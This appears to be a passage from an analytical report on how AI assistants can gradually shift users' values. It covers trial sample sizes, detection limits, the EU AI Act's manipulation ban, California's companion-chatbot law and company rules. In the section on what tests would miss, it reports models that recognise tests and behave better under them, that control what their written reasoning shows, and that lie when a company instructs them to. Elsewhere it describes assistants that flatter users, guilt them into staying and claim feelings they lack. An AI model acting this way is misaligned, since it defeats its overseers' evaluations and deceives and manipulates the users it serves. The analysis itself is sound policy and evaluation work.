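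Researchers often express an effect as a standardised difference *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If ratings of valued traits have a standard deviation of 20 points, a *d* of 0.2 is a gap of 4 points. A randomly chosen person from the group with the higher average would outscore one from the other group about 56% of the time.

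To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 393$$

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The trial therefore needs 786 people to finish. If a fifth are expected to drop out, it should recruit about 984. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample, so detecting a *d* of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group.

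These numbers assume one main outcome. If the researchers tested seven independent outcomes, they would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁷) even if the two assistants had identical effects. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the seven would prevent this, but each group would then need about 624 people. Merner and colleagues made no such correction, because they wanted to catch any possible harm. That is sensible for a first search, as long as a second trial checks any effects found.

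Rare harms require a different calculation. If a harm strikes one user in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

or about 3,000 users. With 393 people using the approval-trained version, the chance of seeing even one case is only about a third. Such a harm could easily go unseen in the trial and still affect 100,000 people in a product with 100 million users.

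One case would not show that the assistant was responsible, since people also have breakdowns without using an assistant. Suppose the harm normally strikes one person in 1,000 and the assistant doubles the rate to two in 1,000. A study would need about 23,500 people per group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase. Researchers are unlikely to interview that many people and their friends, so they have to look for rare harms through monitoring after release, complaints and careful study of individual cases.

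### What these tests would miss

**Slow changes are hard to detect.** An effect that grows steadily to a *d* of 0.2 over a year would be only 0.05 after three months, and detecting it then would take about 6,300 people per group. A longer trial would help, but the assistant might change before it ended. OpenAI, for example, lists separate May and June updates to one model, GPT-5.5 Instant. A company could keep one version unchanged for volunteers, or keep following the same people as the models change. The second approach is closer to how people really use assistants, but makes it harder to tell which version caused an effect.

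A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found from Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so that reasoning may not show that it has recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

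An assistant is less likely to recognise a trial with real users as a test than a scripted one, because most of the conversations are about people's actual jobs and families. Questions about the assistant's aims are easier to recognise as a test, so evaluators could ask them at unpredictable times in ordinary conversations and compare the answers with what the assistant does when nobody asks.

An assistant's honesty may also depend on who is instructing it. Claude Mythos 5.1 lied more readily than recent Claude models when a company instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. An evaluator should therefore test the finished product with the company's instructions in place, since the underlying model might answer honestly without them.

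**Rating scales can miss a change in what a value means to the user.** A man might list honesty as something he doesn't want to lose and rate himself 80 on it both before and after the trial. Before the trial, he meant telling friends things they would rather not hear. After three months with an assistant that praises his tact, he means only that he doesn't tell outright lies. Showing him his original description makes the change easier to notice, but he may read the old words in the new way. A friend might notice that he no longer tells her when she is making a mistake, or she might just find him easier company.

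## What laws and company rules say about manipulation by AI

A gradual change in someone's values is hard to detect in a study and even harder to prove in court. Most laws on manipulative AI therefore either make harm a condition of a violation or require a few easily checked safeguards. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025.

### The European ban

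The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published the same month, divide the main ban, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to decide in an informed way, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
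4. This causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong by accident would not normally count as deceptive, but one that behaves well only when it recognises a test might.

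The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as requiring intent. A system can fall under the ban if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they earned approval from human raters. That describes the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. If the manipulation is incidental, the ban does not apply to a provider that took suitable precautions. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so a guilt-inducing goodnight message is not exempt just because it is obvious.

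To decide whether a technique distorts behaviour, regulators normally consider its effect on an average member of the group it targets. They may instead consider its effect on a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised, as it could be with an assistant that remembers its user. The distortion only has to be likely, even if it hasn't happened yet. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot would break the law if users could be expected to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, even though its provider only wanted them to be healthy.

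The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts. The Commission contrasts two companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, and could be illegal. The other keeps users more engaged through its humanlike manner but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, and is legal. The warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested made people want more AI companionship but did not measurably affect their emotional health, so these chatbots would probably be legal too.

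Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that these people's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. One example is a toy that praises children for taking on increasingly dangerous challenges. Loneliness is not on the list because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under the main ban.

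### Therapy and consent

Consent can make a hidden technique lawful. The European Commission accepts subliminal methods in a language course if the provider is open about them and users freely agree. It also accepts them in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. The San Francisco patient had likewise agreed to her implant's bursts, which she could not feel.

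The Commission also considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. This example is harder to defend, because the Commission does not mention whether users agreed to the method. If they did not, using it wrongs them in the same way that the surgeon wrongs his patient by secretly adding a setting to lift the patient's mood.

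### Enforcement and amendments

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the enforcement rules applied only from 2 August 2026, and member states were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 had a national contact point on the Commission's list in March, seven months after the deadline.

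*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved some of this work to the European Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These systems should include the best-known assistants. National regulators would usually remain responsible for a companion app built on another company's model.

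The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but these do not address manipulation of users. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The European Commission also considered companion apps, therapy chatbots and addictive design, and decided to monitor them. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it argued that the bans in Article 5 already cover the most harmful cases. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list, largely because nobody had much experience of applying it. Just over 10% of the 547 businesses, organisations and individuals who answered a public consultation proposed new bans, but the Commission counted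 everyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

A recent German study illustrates how much the ban does not cover. In *KI-Chatbots*, Nicolaus (2026) reports that the country's consumer federation found chatbots claiming feelings and experiences they don't have. Meta AI described a pleasant moment with the user in the kitchen, where the user had soup and it had salad. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a 13-year-old that her message made them sad. A regulator might call such replies deceptive, but to apply the ban it would also have to find that they distorted a decision and that significant harm was likely to follow. Nicolaus concludes that European law has so far given people little protection.

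### Companion chatbots and neurotechnology

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, takes a different approach. Its sponsors wanted to address "emotional manipulation risks", according to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). But the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has no rule against manipulation and no limit on designing for engagement. It instead requires operators to:

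- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might be misled
- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI.

An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties are much easier to enforce than the European ban, because a court can check whether a notice appeared without deciding how it affected anyone's mind. They also do less about manipulation, since the woman whose assistant makes her feel guilty for going to bed already knows that it is an AI. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required outside audits with published summaries, though only of compliance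 with the bill itself.

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, AB 1064, in 2025. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it targeted "addictive engagement". Newsday reports that it would have covered systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions. The industry objected that the bill would also have taken away useful products such as AI tutors. This objection has some merit, since a good tutor also remembers a pupil and asks how she is getting on.

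The nearest international standard for brain implants is the non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It stresses freedom of thought and informed consent, and calls for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It covers technology that measures or acts on the nervous system, so it probably does not cover an assistant that only exchanges text with its user, even if the assistant strongly affects the user's mood.

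### Company rules

AI companies can forbid conduct that the law allows. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids manipulation whether or not it causes harm. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing the person's reasoning. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

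Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly told models not to flatter users or steer them by concealing relevant facts. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in October 2026.

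Anthropic's rules match the conditions about openness, reasons and independence more closely than any of these laws do. But endorsement on reflection is a weak safeguard if months of conversation have shaped how the user reflects. The constitution also governs how the model behaves, while the condition about gain depends on what the company rewards in training and how it makes money. Anthropic also interprets its own rules and can rewrite them. The rules are useful to outsiders mainly as a public standard to test the product against.

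### What the laws leave out

The table compares the two main laws with the seven conditions for an assistant that affects how its user feels or what she wants.

| Condition | EU ban on manipulation | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| She chose the target | Not required, though consent can make a technique lawful | Not covered |
| She can find out about the influence | Only if hiding it is likely to lead to significant harm | She must learn that it is an AI, but not what it is trying to do |
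| Reasons or specific consent | Only if significant harm is likely | Not covered |
| Separate consent to changed values | Only if the change leads to a harmful decision | Not covered |
| She can stop and undo it | Lasting harm is more likely to count as significant | Break reminders for known minors |
| No gain from changes she would reject | Not covered | Not covered |
| She can judge and cope alone | Dependence counts if it is seriously harmful | Break reminders for known minors |

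The largest gap in these rules is slow change without evident harm. In the novelist's case, the assistant flattered her until she preferred praise to criticism. A regulator could argue that the assistant had learned a manipulative technique from her ratings. But it is hard to identify a decision she would not otherwise have made, and a weaker novel is probably not a significant harm. She is also unlikely to complain, because she enjoys the praise.

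The mother whose assistant gradually made her care less about her son's schooling is a stronger case, because the European ban also covers harm to other people. In this respect the law is broader than the seven conditions, which protect only the user. A regulator would have to show that the assistant systematically responded more warmly when she played down the problem, that this impaired her judgement, and that she stopped trying to get him back to school as a result. It would also matter whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

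The European Commission asks for a plausible causal link, which is less than scientific proof. Even so, the company could reply that she was exhausted, or that she had thought it over and changed her mind. Her conversations alone might not show which explanation is right. A trial comparing her assistant with another version would be better evidence, but regulators would often have to rely on the company to run one.

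Other European laws fill part of the gap. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The assistant that used only true statements to stop a customer from cancelling might therefore break consumer law even though the AI Act's ban would not apply. But consumer law mainly covers economic decisions, so it is less useful when an assistant changes how someone feels about her family.

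### How much harm the law should require

There is a good case for a high threshold. The Commission wants regulators to read Article 5 narrowly, partly because breaking it carries the Act's largest fines. Companies need to know in advance what is illegal, and serious injury or financial loss is easier to recognise than a loss of autonomy. Without a harm requirement, officials might also have to decide which of a person's preferences are really theirs. The flattered novelist and the man whose assistant persuaded him to learn the piano gave identical ratings, and few people would want a regulator to decide whether the man's love of music is really his own.

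One argument against requiring harm is that manipulation can wrong people without harming them in any way a regulator would recognise, as the surgeon with the secret setting does. Requiring harm also delays action until damage is likely, when a change in someone's values may already be hard to reverse. And it works badly for small effects on many people. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies to a goodbye typically kept people for about a minute longer. No single delay is a significant harm, but an app could cause millions of them every night. The Commission does consider scale and repetition, which helps, but it is unclear how many lost minutes would amount to significant harm.

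A high threshold seems right for a ban that carries fines of up to 7% of turnover, but not if the ban is the only protection. Lawmakers could add lighter rules against conduct that is wrong regardless of its effects and is fairly easy to prove. For example, if an assistant denies that its developer trained it to prolong conversations, a regulator can check that claim against the developer's records without examining anyone's preferences.

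The 2026 ban on intimate deepfakes could be a model for rules on manipulation. A provider breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, so a regulator need not prove what happened to a particular victim. A similar rule could cover assistants that repeatedly lie about their aims or use guilt to stop people from leaving. It would work less well for subtler influence, which is usually harder to recognise than an intimate image. A single warm reply may look harmless until someone reads it alongside six months of others. For such slow changes, lawmakers could require the largest developers to run long trials and publish the results.
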